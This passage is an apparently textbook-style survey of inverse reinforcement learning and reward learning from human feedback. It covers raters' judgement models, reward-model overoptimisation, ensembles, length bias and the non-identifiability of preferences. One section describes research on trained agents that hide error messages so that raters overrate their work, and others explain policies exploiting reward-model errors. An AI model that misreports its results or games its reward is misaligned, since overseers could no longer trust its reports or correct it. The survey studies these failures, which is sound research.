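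This makes it possible to study choices whose consequences are hard to describe with probabilities. Lee, Sudhir and Wang studied readers of serialised fiction deciding whether to continue to the next episode. The state included the text of the chapters, and nobody could easily write down the probability of each possible next chapter. Rawat and Rust also describe an estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt that applies the same idea to Hotz and Miller's method. When the dynamics follow a simple, known formula, this estimator is less precise than methods that use the formula, but those methods lose their advantage as the formula has more unknown parameters.

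The recorded states came from the actual dynamics, so averaging over them amounts to assuming that the chooser's beliefs match the actual frequencies. Rawat and Rust therefore point out that model-free methods still assume rational expectations, even though beliefs don't appear explicitly in the program.

Suppose a reader must pay $1 to read the last chapter of a story and does so half the time. Under softmax choice, paying and stopping must be equally attractive. If the reader believes that half of last chapters are good, and bad ones are worth nothing, a good one must be worth $2. But if only a fifth are actually good, a model-free method, which averages over the real chapters, will estimate that a good one is worth $5. The method overestimates how much the reader values good endings because it doesn't account for the reader's excessive optimism about getting one.

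More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 5 more precise but no closer to 2. Asking readers what they expect might help. Cognitive scientists have built models that allow for false beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Baker and co-authors in which an observer explains someone's actions by inferring both what the person wants and what the person believes.

### From city streets to a damaged robot

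Route choice, as in the Google Maps study, comes close to meeting the classical assumption. A left turn leads to the same street every time. Google has the map, most drivers know the roads they use, and the planner that applies the fitted reward searches the same map. Researchers fitted that reward, which has 360 million parameters, to 110 million trips, and Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning to a real setting.

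The assumption doesn't hold completely, because drivers may misjudge traffic or not know about a back road. The model has more parameters than the network has states, so it can give an unfamiliar road a low reward of its own. That reward would correctly predict today's trips but mispredict what drivers do once a phone shows them the road. Rawat and Rust make a related point, arguing that a study of taxi routes in Shanghai succeeded because roads have predictable consequences and because the researchers wanted to match observed routes, not predict responses to a change.

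The simulated four-legged robot from the last section shows what can happen when the dynamics do change. The robot that failed after researchers disabled two of its legs had learned by generative adversarial imitation, a method that Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. The method trains two networks against each other. A classifier tries to tell the expert's movements from the learner's, and the learner gets a reward for movements that the classifier attributes to the expert. The best possible classifier gives the probability

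D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / [d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a)],

where d_E and d_π measure how often the expert and the learner take action a in state s.

Those frequencies depend on the body as well as the goal. A four-legged walker often passes through certain postures because it pushes off with four legs. The classifier rewards those postures, and its score doesn't separate the goal of moving forward from the four-legged way of doing it. When the learner has copied the expert perfectly, the two frequencies are equal and D is 0.5 everywhere, so the final classifier gives walking and lying still the same score. It therefore can't guide a robot that must find a different gait.

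Even a correct reward isn't enough if the learner has a poor model of the new environment. Someone who infers a reward from city driving and trains a vehicle in an inaccurate simulation of country roads may still end up with a vehicle that drives badly. Rawat and Rust note that most successful uses of reinforcement learning on complex problems rely on an accurate simulator, and that nobody has a general way to build one from limited data. But transfer can work, and they cite a study by Zhuang and co-authors in which rewards inferred from human driving guided a vehicle well in situations absent from its training.

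### When raters see only part of what happened

When a language model writes a single reply, everyone knows the dynamics. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and each new token (a word or fragment of a word) is added to the end. The rater sees the entire result. This changes when the model can run programs, send messages or work on a task for hours, because its actions then affect files and people, and a rater may see only a log or a final summary.

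Leon Lang and co-authors studied this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assumed that a rater forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and judges by the average value under that belief. They proved that, under certain conditions, training on such judgements produces a policy that shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means leading raters to overestimate how well the policy did, and overjustification means sacrificing real performance to make a better impression.

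Suppose two agents install software, where success is worth 1 and failure 0, and a rater takes a log without error messages as proof of success. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time and leaves error messages in the log when it fails, so its average score is 0.8. Agent B succeeds only 70% of the time but suppresses the messages, so the rater gives it a score of 1 every time and training favours B.

Overjustification can occur even when every installation succeeds. Suppose one agent installs the software silently, which leaves the rater only 60% sure that it worked, so she gives the agent 0.6. Another agent prints pages of checks, which convince her but waste time worth 0.1. She rates this agent higher, at 0.9, although the silent agent was worth 1.

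In both cases the rater makes no error in comparing what she believes happened. If she knew that B hid its messages, she would value a clean log from B at 0.7 and prefer A. She does not know how events produce the log, and the policy in training can change that relationship after she has formed her beliefs.

Lang and co-authors also asked what a developer can learn from feedback if they know exactly what raters see and what raters assume about the rest. Sometimes the feedback determines the value of every course of events, up to a constant, but sometimes it doesn't. If two outcomes always leave the same log, and a rater who sees that log always thinks them 60% and 40% likely, her choices depend only on 0.6 times the value of the first plus 0.4 times the value of the second. A developer could raise one value and lower the other so that this sum stays the same, and none of her choices would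 change.

### Judging results or judging decisions

A rater who sees a whole clip may still have to think about what comes after it. Researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often show raters pairs of short clips. The usual model applies softmax choice to the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that this leaves out something people care about.

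In one example from Knox and colleagues, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car that was about to hit the wall escapes with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's partial return, while the crash hasn't happened yet in the first, so the first clip has the higher partial return. Knox and colleagues suspected that most people would prefer the second.

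They proposed that raters judge regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best decisions. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the most that anyone could still earn from state s.

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 for each move and 50 for reaching its destination, which is five moves away. The starting position is worth 45. Two moves towards the destination give a total reward of −2 and reach a position worth 47, so the regret is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0. Two moves in the wrong direction also give −2 but reach a position worth 43, so the regret is 4. Both clips have the same partial return, −2.

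To judge partial return, a rater only needs to know the value of what happened in the clip, but to judge regret, she also needs to know what could happen next and what the best decisions would be. The regret model therefore requires the rater to know what classical theory required the chooser to know.

When chance is involved, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the clip, so that a good decision has no regret even if it turns out badly. Suppose a gamble wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative pays nothing. The gamble is worth taking because it gains 0.5 on average, but if the prize were 9, it would lose 0.5 on average. A rater who always picks the clip with the higher partial return would rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing with either prize. A developer couldn't learn from these rankings whether to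 gamble. A rater who judged regret would prefer the gamble when the prize was 11, even in a clip where it lost.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the set of optimal policies. Comparisons based on partial return may not, even if the raters' choices are noisy. For example, adding 2 to the reward for every move changes the van's reward per move from -1 to 1. If all clips have the same number of moves, this adds the same amount to each clip's partial return and changes no comparison. But the new reward encourages the van never to arrive. If each clip is a single action, the comparisons also can't reveal the discount factor, because it has no effect on partial return.

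### What people judged in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects online and taught them a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, coins earned $1, and roadblocks lost $1. The subjects played the game, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

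Knox and colleagues scored each model by its average log loss on held-out preferences, where lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. This means partial return typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the choice a subject made, and regret about 57%. Regret fit better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position.

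The researchers also used the preferences to infer rewards and trained policies on them. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when the sets of preferences were small, while both models did so when the sets were large. The researchers had added a second batch of clip pairs to help the partial return model, which produced policies worse than random driving without them.

The game favoured regret in one respect, because the subjects had learned the rules and could see the map, but Knox and colleagues had designed it so that the best route was hard to find from most positions. The results show that people take the future into account when they know how the game works, but not how well they would do so for an agent editing a large program.

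### Mistaking a judgement of decisions for a reward

Most developers assume partial return. If raters actually judge regret, what does the reward model learn? Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns the optimal advantage,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

which is zero for the best action in each state and negative for the others.

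Using the exact advantage as a reward does little harm while the dynamics stay the same. The best action scores zero in every state, so a learner loses nothing by taking it and can't gain later by taking another. In simulations, agents learned faster from the advantage than from the true reward, because each immediate score already reflected future rewards.

Approximation errors can do more damage. If the estimated scores around a loop add up to more than zero, an agent can keep collecting them by repeating the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the task, even when that is a bad idea. Knox and colleagues compared an agent that treated the estimate as a reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. Their performance differed in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which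 agent did better. Including the period after a task ends, with a reward of zero, moved the highest score in each state closer to zero.

The advantage also depends on the old dynamics, so it fails the same way the shaped reward did when the bridge collapsed. In that example, the advantage is 0 for walking and −0.8 for stopping, so an agent that kept these scores would still set out after the collapse. The raters were right at the time, but they were judging decisions made while the bridge was standing.

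Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. The user's next message depends on the model's reply, so the dynamics include the user. Yet developers have commonly trained models to maximise the score of each reply separately, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. This ignores the reply's later effects if raters judge only its immediate quality. If they judge regret, the score already includes the rest of the conversation, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The program is the same under both interpretations. Knox and colleagues prefer the regret interpretation because it removes the arbitrary assumption that the discount factor is 0, but it requires raters to foresee how users will respond.

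### Teaching raters to fit the model

Developers could also try to change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game. They showed some subjects each clip's partial return or regret. They trained others, with practice and feedback, to work out one of these quantities and choose by it. For a third group, they changed only the question, asking which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

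The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly if it always picks the clip with the better figure. Each pair of numbers gives the control group first, then the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Show the figure | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Train the rater | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Change the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |
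| Train in one game, test in another | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |

Showing the figures worked well for both models but isn't practical, because the developer would already have to know the reward. Training also worked for both models in the original game. Changing the question had a statistically significant effect only for partial return. The studies were small, with about 40 subjects per group for showing the figures and nine or ten per group for the others.

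In every row, regret predicted the control group's choices better than partial return did, which left less room to move people towards regret. People also seemed to find regret more natural. On a scale from 1 to 7, trained subjects rated their agreement with the regret rule at 6.3 and with the partial return rule at 4.2. But in the study that switched games, subjects trained on regret rated their ability to calculate it at 4.6, while those trained on partial return rated theirs at 6.0. The regret group also found it harder to concentrate. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that relying on intuition might tire people less than explicit calculation.

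A closer fit to the model didn't always lead to a better reward. When subjects trained on partial return chose between randomly generated clips, the rewards inferred from their choices often produced poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the constant that can't be determined from partial return. Determining it requires comparisons in which one run ends earlier than the other, and the random clips included too few of these.

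In most of these experiments, each action had a fixed result, so a good decision always led to a good position. To separate the two, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. They compared the regret model with one in which raters judge where the van actually ended up and what it earned on the way. For subjects who saw the neutral question, the regret model predicted 65.9% of choices and the outcome model predicted 67.8%. Rewording the question to favour either model did not significantly change how well that model fitted. So it remains unclear whether raters blame an agent for bad luck.

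Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect both kinds of judgement. Judgements of outcomes would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgements of decisions would show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

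## What took the place of the quadratic cost?

Whether raters judge outcomes or decisions, someone has to choose the form of the objective inferred from their judgements. Control theorists chose a quadratic cost mainly because it made the mathematics tractable, but it also limited the harm from a bad estimate. For the self-heating reactor, the analyst had to estimate only the ratio q/r. For any positive ratio, the cost is lowest at the set point and there is a single best gain. That gain is always above 2, which keeps the reactor stable. An analyst who infers 2.6 instead of 3 gets a slightly sluggish controller that still brings the reactor to the set point.

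The quadratic form also determines the cost of states that nobody has observed. With q = 3, a deviation of 10 degrees costs 300, even if the record contains no deviation above one degree. This extrapolation can be wrong. For example, no quadratic describes the cost when a vessel cracks at 20 degrees. But the analyst knows in advance what cost the formula assigns to those states.

### From chosen features to neural networks

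The reactor's cost is a weighted sum of two features, x² and u². In 2000, Ng and Russell kept the weighted sum but let the analyst choose the features. Because many choices of weights fit the same behaviour, they preferred those under which the observed policy outperformed the alternatives by the widest margin.

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner can do well without finding the right weights. Suppose a driver's trips average six miles of interstate and two left turns. A learner whose trips have the same averages earns the same total reward as the driver, whatever a mile or a turn is worth. The guarantee holds only if the list of features is complete. Unlike the quadratic cost, a weighted sum has no built-in best value. If speed has a positive weight, 200 miles an hour earns more reward than 70 unless the analyst included danger as a feature.

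Levine and Koltun (2012) allowed more complicated rewards and used a quadratic only as a local approximation. Their method needs the probability of a demonstrated action compared with all the alternatives, which is hard to compute for continuous actions. They therefore approximated the reward around each demonstration by its slope g and its downward curvature c. For a single continuous action, this gives

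log P(action) ≈ −g²/(2c) + ½ log(c/2π).

A demonstration is probable if the reward is nearly flat there (small g) and falls quickly on both sides (large c). The demonstrated movement has to be better than small variations of it, but a completely different movement may be better still. Because g and c describe the reward only near the demonstrations, the method learns little about the reward far from them.

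Finn and co-authors (2016) replaced the hand-chosen features with a neural network and used the resulting costs to train a robot to place dishes and pour. Their cost was still quadratic, but in the features the network learned, so it had no known shape in terms of the robot's position.

Reward models for language usually replace the quadratic cost with a language model that computes the score directly. The reactor had one unknown ratio and the taxi study had 22 weights, while the reward models in the experiments below have from 3 million to more than 70 billion parameters. The objective is still a single number for each outcome, as it was for Kalman.

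### The KL penalty as a charge on effort

The charge on control effort also survived, in the form of the KL penalty. For two Gaussian policies with the same variance v and means m and m₀,

KL = (m − m₀)² / (2v).

If u is the difference between the means, the penalty β KL equals (β/2v)u², which is the reactor's control penalty ru² with r = β/(2v). The engineer penalizes departures from zero control, while the developer penalizes departures from what the reference policy would do. For a given u, the developer's penalty is smaller where the reference policy already varies a lot.

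For example, suppose a reference model writes answers averaging 100 words, with a standard deviation of 50. Let L be an answer's length in hundreds of words, and suppose its true quality is 4L − L², which is highest at 200 words. Raters compare answers of 50 to 150 words. Over that range, the straight line 2L + 1 differs from the true quality by at most 0.25 points, so a reward model might learn that line.

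| Average length | True quality | Reward model's score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 200 words | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 300 words | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 400 words | 0 | 9 | 18 |

(For simplicity, the first two figures are for an answer of exactly the average length.)

The policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty writes answers averaging 100 + 50/β words. With β = 0.5 it averages 200 words, the ideal length. With β = 1/6 it averages 400 words, and quality falls to zero while the score triples. The developer can't choose the right β from the score alone, because the right β depends on where true quality peaks. As β approaches zero, the length grows without limit, just as the reactor's best gain does when control carries no penalty. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that with a finite set of responses and no penalty, the best policy always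 gives the top-scoring response.

The KL penalty for always giving one particular response has a maximum, whereas the reactor's penalty on control effort grows without limit as the controller pushes harder. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million response, the maximum was 6.9 points, so a scoring error of 10 points could outweigh it.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

Overoptimisation happens when a policy's score keeps improving while its true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels.

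They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues called KL "a quadratic metric of distance" and therefore measured the distance travelled by its square root, d. The gain in gold score followed

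d(α − κd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − κ log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and κ are fitted numbers. The answer-length example follows the first formula exactly, with α = 1.41 and κ = 0.5. The researchers fitted that formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the gold score to responses unlike those in the training data, and gave answer length as an example. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of the same variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score would be real, but the gold score would still rise. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. A KL penalty only made the policy stop sooner and did not improve the gold score at any given distance, although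 the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

The same formula fits methods that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

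Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the amount of KL that the policy may use.

Both parts come from the problem of picking the best of many random draws. Suppose the quality of the reference model's responses is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference model can raise average quality by at most σ√(2K), and reaching that limit requires knowing the true quality of each response. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of that many draws is about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. If all of those responses could answer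 the prompt, a thousand comparisons would support a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million at most 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data would therefore raise the maximum gain by 38%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can add little quality and may exploit errors in the proxy.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached. √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation between proxies with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy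 or collecting human ratings.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did train policies in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. Their reward models were language models that picked the better of two stories, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The gold model was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of held-out votes. The reward models that reasoned first agreed with the gold model more often at every size tested. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies reached a higher gold rating when trained with the reward models that answered immediately.

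In one run, the policy trained by a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. By the end of that run, a policy trained by a judge of the same kind that had no specialised training was ahead, at 542. So a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of stories poorly predicted how well it would train a policy, which keeps changing what the judge has to compare.

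The experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself caused the problem. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the gold model itself answered immediately. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit their average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much this helps. Suppose J reward models have errors of variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of the average has variance

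σ² [1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ].

With a correlation of 0.5 between reward models, using five cuts the variance by 40%, and no number of models can cut it by more than half. In one test, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the errors they share. Suppose every model gives two extra points for a confident tone. They would give the same scores if confident answers really were two points better, so only an outside measure of quality could expose the mistake.

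Afrin and Shihab also tried five reward models on 120 school mathematics problems, using them to pick one of 32 answers to each. Averaging the five models' scores raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points over a typical single model and reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the benefit might differ with a stronger one.

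Developers can also subtract points when reward models disagree. If the possible rewards for a response have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance s², Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the cautious score

μ − s²/(2β).

With β = 0.5, a response with mean 3 and variance 4 gets −1, while one with mean 2 and variance 0.5 gets 1.5. The formula comes from imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. If the developer instead averages over the uncertainty by a standard Bayesian argument, the sign changes and uncertainty adds a bonus. Probability theory therefore doesn't determine whether to be cautious. Hahami and colleagues present no experiments. A mistake that every model shares also leaves s² at zero, so the formula doesn't penalize it.

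### Collecting new comparisons

Retraining addresses the lack of data more directly. After the policy changes, developers collect comparisons of its new responses, train a new reward model and optimise again. In the answer-length example, raters would now see 400-word answers and mark them down.

Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds should add κ d log k to the final score. The second round would add 0.69κd and the fourth only 0.29κd. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found similarly diminishing gains over four rounds. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank and most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, but some overoptimisation remained.

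The best procedure was to train each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the policy from the original model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often did not recover after overoptimising. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds added little when those models were small, though it helped more with larger ones. All the models were tiny by current standards (the policy had 410 million parameters), and a gold model was again used in place of people.

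### Putting structure back

Another approach is to restrict the form of the reward again, so that people can inspect it or know its limits.

One option is to write the reward as a program. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads demonstrations and writes Python functions that should give high scores to an expert's states and low scores to others. The system keeps the functions that do this best, shows the language model where they fail and asks it to improve them. Anyone who can read code can then check what the reward depends on.

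Sapora and colleagues tested this on simple maze tasks, with eight expert demonstrations per task. In a maze where the agent must open two doors, agents trained on the inferred program succeeded every time, compared with 37% for generative adversarial imitation, which had 2,000 demonstrations. The comparison favoured the program because it received a list of the objects in the maze, while the adversarial method worked from images. On a new task that required finding a matching door, agents trained on the program succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

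The programs worked less well when the state was a long list of numbers. For a simulated humanoid, adversarial imitation with 200 demonstrations scored about 6,500, and the programs scored at most about 5,900. It is also hard to see how a short program could recognise a good apology. Programs can have loopholes too. In the simulated robot tasks, the researchers repeatedly trained an agent on the current program and used its behaviour as new examples of what not to reward, so even this structured reward needed fresh data from the policy.

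A rubric lists criteria in ordinary language, with points for each, and a language model checks which ones a response meets. For the email to the professor, it might give three points for an apology and two for proposing a new deadline. The score is again a weighted sum of features, which the language model measures. A developer can see why a draft scored 5, and no draft can score more than the total available. But the rubric gives no credit for a quality that its author left out, and a policy may still learn to write sentences that the language model wrongly counts as an apology.

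A reward can also be a probability distribution over a fixed set of ratings, as in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward From Preferences* (2026). Suppose a reward model gives response A a 60% chance of being a 4 and a 40% chance of being a 2, and is certain that response B is a 3. It predicts that A will win 60% of comparisons. A wide or two-peaked distribution can show that the model is unsure or that raters disagree, which a single score can't. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every distribution is a Gumbel curve of the same shape. The paper also uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to anchor the ratings. These labels show whether either response is any good, which comparisons alone don't, but someone has to provide them.

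Fixed ratings also limit how far a policy can move before the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward. If the reward is the average rating on a scale from 1 to 10, changing the policy can gain at most 9 points. With β = 0.5, the best policy therefore never has a KL above 18, however wrong the ratings are. It can still exploit mistakes in the ratings within that limit, as the policy in the answer-length example did with a KL of exactly 18.

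The evidence for this method is a 2.9% to 7.4% improvement in accuracy on standard tests of reward models. Those tests use fixed sets of responses, and Raychev and colleagues found that judges with higher scores on such a set usually produced worse policies when used for training.

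## Do human raters err in the way reward learning assumes?

When researchers label data with a gold reward model, the labels match the model's scores except for any error the researchers choose to add. Human raters make their own mistakes, so a developer who infers what raters value from their choices has to assume something about what those mistakes are like.

Suppose a rater compares two drafts of the email to the professor. The short draft is better by one point, and the long one has 300 more words. If she never errs, she always picks the short draft. If her errors follow the softmax formula with σ = 1, she picks it 73% of the time. If she also unintentionally adds half a point for every 100 words, the long draft seems half a point better to her, and she picks the short one only 38% of the time.

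A rater who changes her mind about the same pair of responses can't be choosing perfectly, so developers usually assume that errors follow a softmax formula. Some derivations of the formula involve no mistakes, but as a model of error it implies that raters are always more likely to choose the better response. Under that assumption, enough judgements of the same pair will show which response is better.

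Some of the error in real judgements averages out like this. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising lawyers to compare documents for 30 legal tasks, each written by a language model prompted to produce versions at three levels of quality. The lawyers picked the version meant to be better in 66.9% of comparisons. Each pair of versions received about 17 judgements, and if each judgement were independently right 66.9% of the time, a majority would be right about 93% of the time. Pooling the lawyers' judgements recovered the intended order well, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match.

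Pooling comparisons doesn't remove an error that a rater repeats. If the rater with the length bias compares the two emails a thousand times, she picks the long one about 620 times. The analyst then concludes with high confidence that the long email is half a point better.

### A length bias fits as well as a taste for length

Let q be the quality of a response and L its length in hundreds of words. The biased rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with the score

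r = q + 0.5L.

A reward model that learns this score fits her choices perfectly, but it would fit equally well for a rater who really does value length at half a point per 100 words. Testing the model on new comparisons doesn't distinguish the two raters, because they make the same choices, and more data only makes the estimate of that half point more precise.

The developer still has to know whether the rater values length or favors longer answers by mistake, because training magnifies the effect. She picks the longer of two otherwise equally good answers only 62% of the time when they differ by 100 words. Suppose the reference model's answers average 100 words with a standard deviation of 50, and their quality doesn't otherwise depend on length. With β = 0.1, the policy that is optimal for her scores writes answers averaging 225 words, which wastes her time unless she values the extra length.

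Developers can remove the influence of length from a reward model, but they first have to decide that length shouldn't affect the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove it but leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length. They may not be, since thorough explanations tend to be long and users sometimes ask for more detail.

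### Separating what people want from how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an analyst can't separate an agent's biases from its objective using behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains everything about how the agent pursues its objective, including its biases. Even when the analyst knows the agent's complete policy π, several pairs of p and R always satisfy p(R) = π. The table applies four of these pairs to the rater.

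| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she picks |
| Follows π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and picks by reflex |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she picks |
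| The true planner, reversed | The true reward, reversed | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and gets every decision backwards |

In the last row, the reversed planner treats any reward as if it had the opposite sign. Reversing the reward as well cancels this out, so the policy stays the same.

A second environment does not help here, because all four pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation. It did resolve the ambiguity in the example of the collapsed bridge, but there the analyst knew that the agent was a softmax chooser. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on a result by Everitt and co-authors that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever a learner does on the agent's behalf, some possible reward makes the learner's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

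A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann formalized Occam's razor by measuring a pair's simplicity as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair that reproduces π contains enough information to compute π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. The first three pairs need only a few lines of code beyond π, so they are about as simple as possible. The fourth adds only two minus signs to the true pair, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's objective from its opposite. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

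They also argued that the true pair is much more complex than the first three, because it has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A planner for those people would have to include that difference. This claim is a conjecture, but the result about the reversed pair doesn't depend on it. Both claims assume an ordinary programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has a one-character name.

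Opposite objectives can be more plausible than they look in the table. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he will. The two objectives are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. Knowing how she reached the decision might show which objective she has, provided we could tell what each step in her reasoning stood for.

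What counts as manipulation also depends on how the analyst divides behaviour into wants and errors. If a misleading advertisement gets people to buy a product, an analyst who treats every purchase as rational will conclude that they like the product. An analyst whose planner allows for misleading advertisements can conclude that they made a mistake and that their preferences never changed.

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions, beyond simplicity, that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. One might be that a person who regrets a choice probably chose badly. The argument therefore still allows us to infer what people want, but some of the premises must come from outside the record of choices.

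### What a modest assumption can guarantee

It is natural to assume that people are more likely to choose the best option than any other. This assumption rules out a rater whose choices reverse their preferences. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) examined what else follows from it by asking when an analyst with unlimited data but the wrong model of error will still reach the right answer.

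If the analyst assumes that the agent always chooses the best action, the inference fails as soon as the agent does anything else. Assuming softmax choice allows for many more kinds of error. The inferred reward has the correct optimal policies as long as the agent's most likely action in each state is the best one, no matter how its errors are spread over the other actions. Skalse and Abate also proved the converse, that the analyst can infer the wrong best policy when the agent's most likely action is not the best one in every state.

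Ranking every policy correctly is harder. Suppose three drafts are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. A softmax rater asked for her favourite would pick them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. A real rater might pick them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, perhaps because the worst draft opens with a good joke. Fitted to those choices, the softmax model still puts the best draft first but scores the worst draft 1.1 points above the middle one. Skalse and Abate proved that the only error that never changes the softmax model's ranking of policies is a wrong value of σ, which stretches or shrinks all the gaps by the same factor.

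Ranking the worst draft above the middle one matters in feedback training, because the KL penalty stops the policy from always choosing the top response. With β = 0.5, the exact solution would multiply the odds of the worst draft relative to the middle one by nine.

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct model of error may not lead to a nearly correct reward. This is true of softmax and any other model in which small changes in the reward cause small changes in behaviour. For example, if one draft is better by 0.02 points, a softmax rater picks it 50.5% of the time. If the real rater picks it 49.5% of the time, the analyst infers a gap of −0.02 and ranks the drafts in the wrong order. Ruling out small rewards doesn't prevent this, because adding 10 points to both drafts makes the rewards large and leaves the gap at 0.02.

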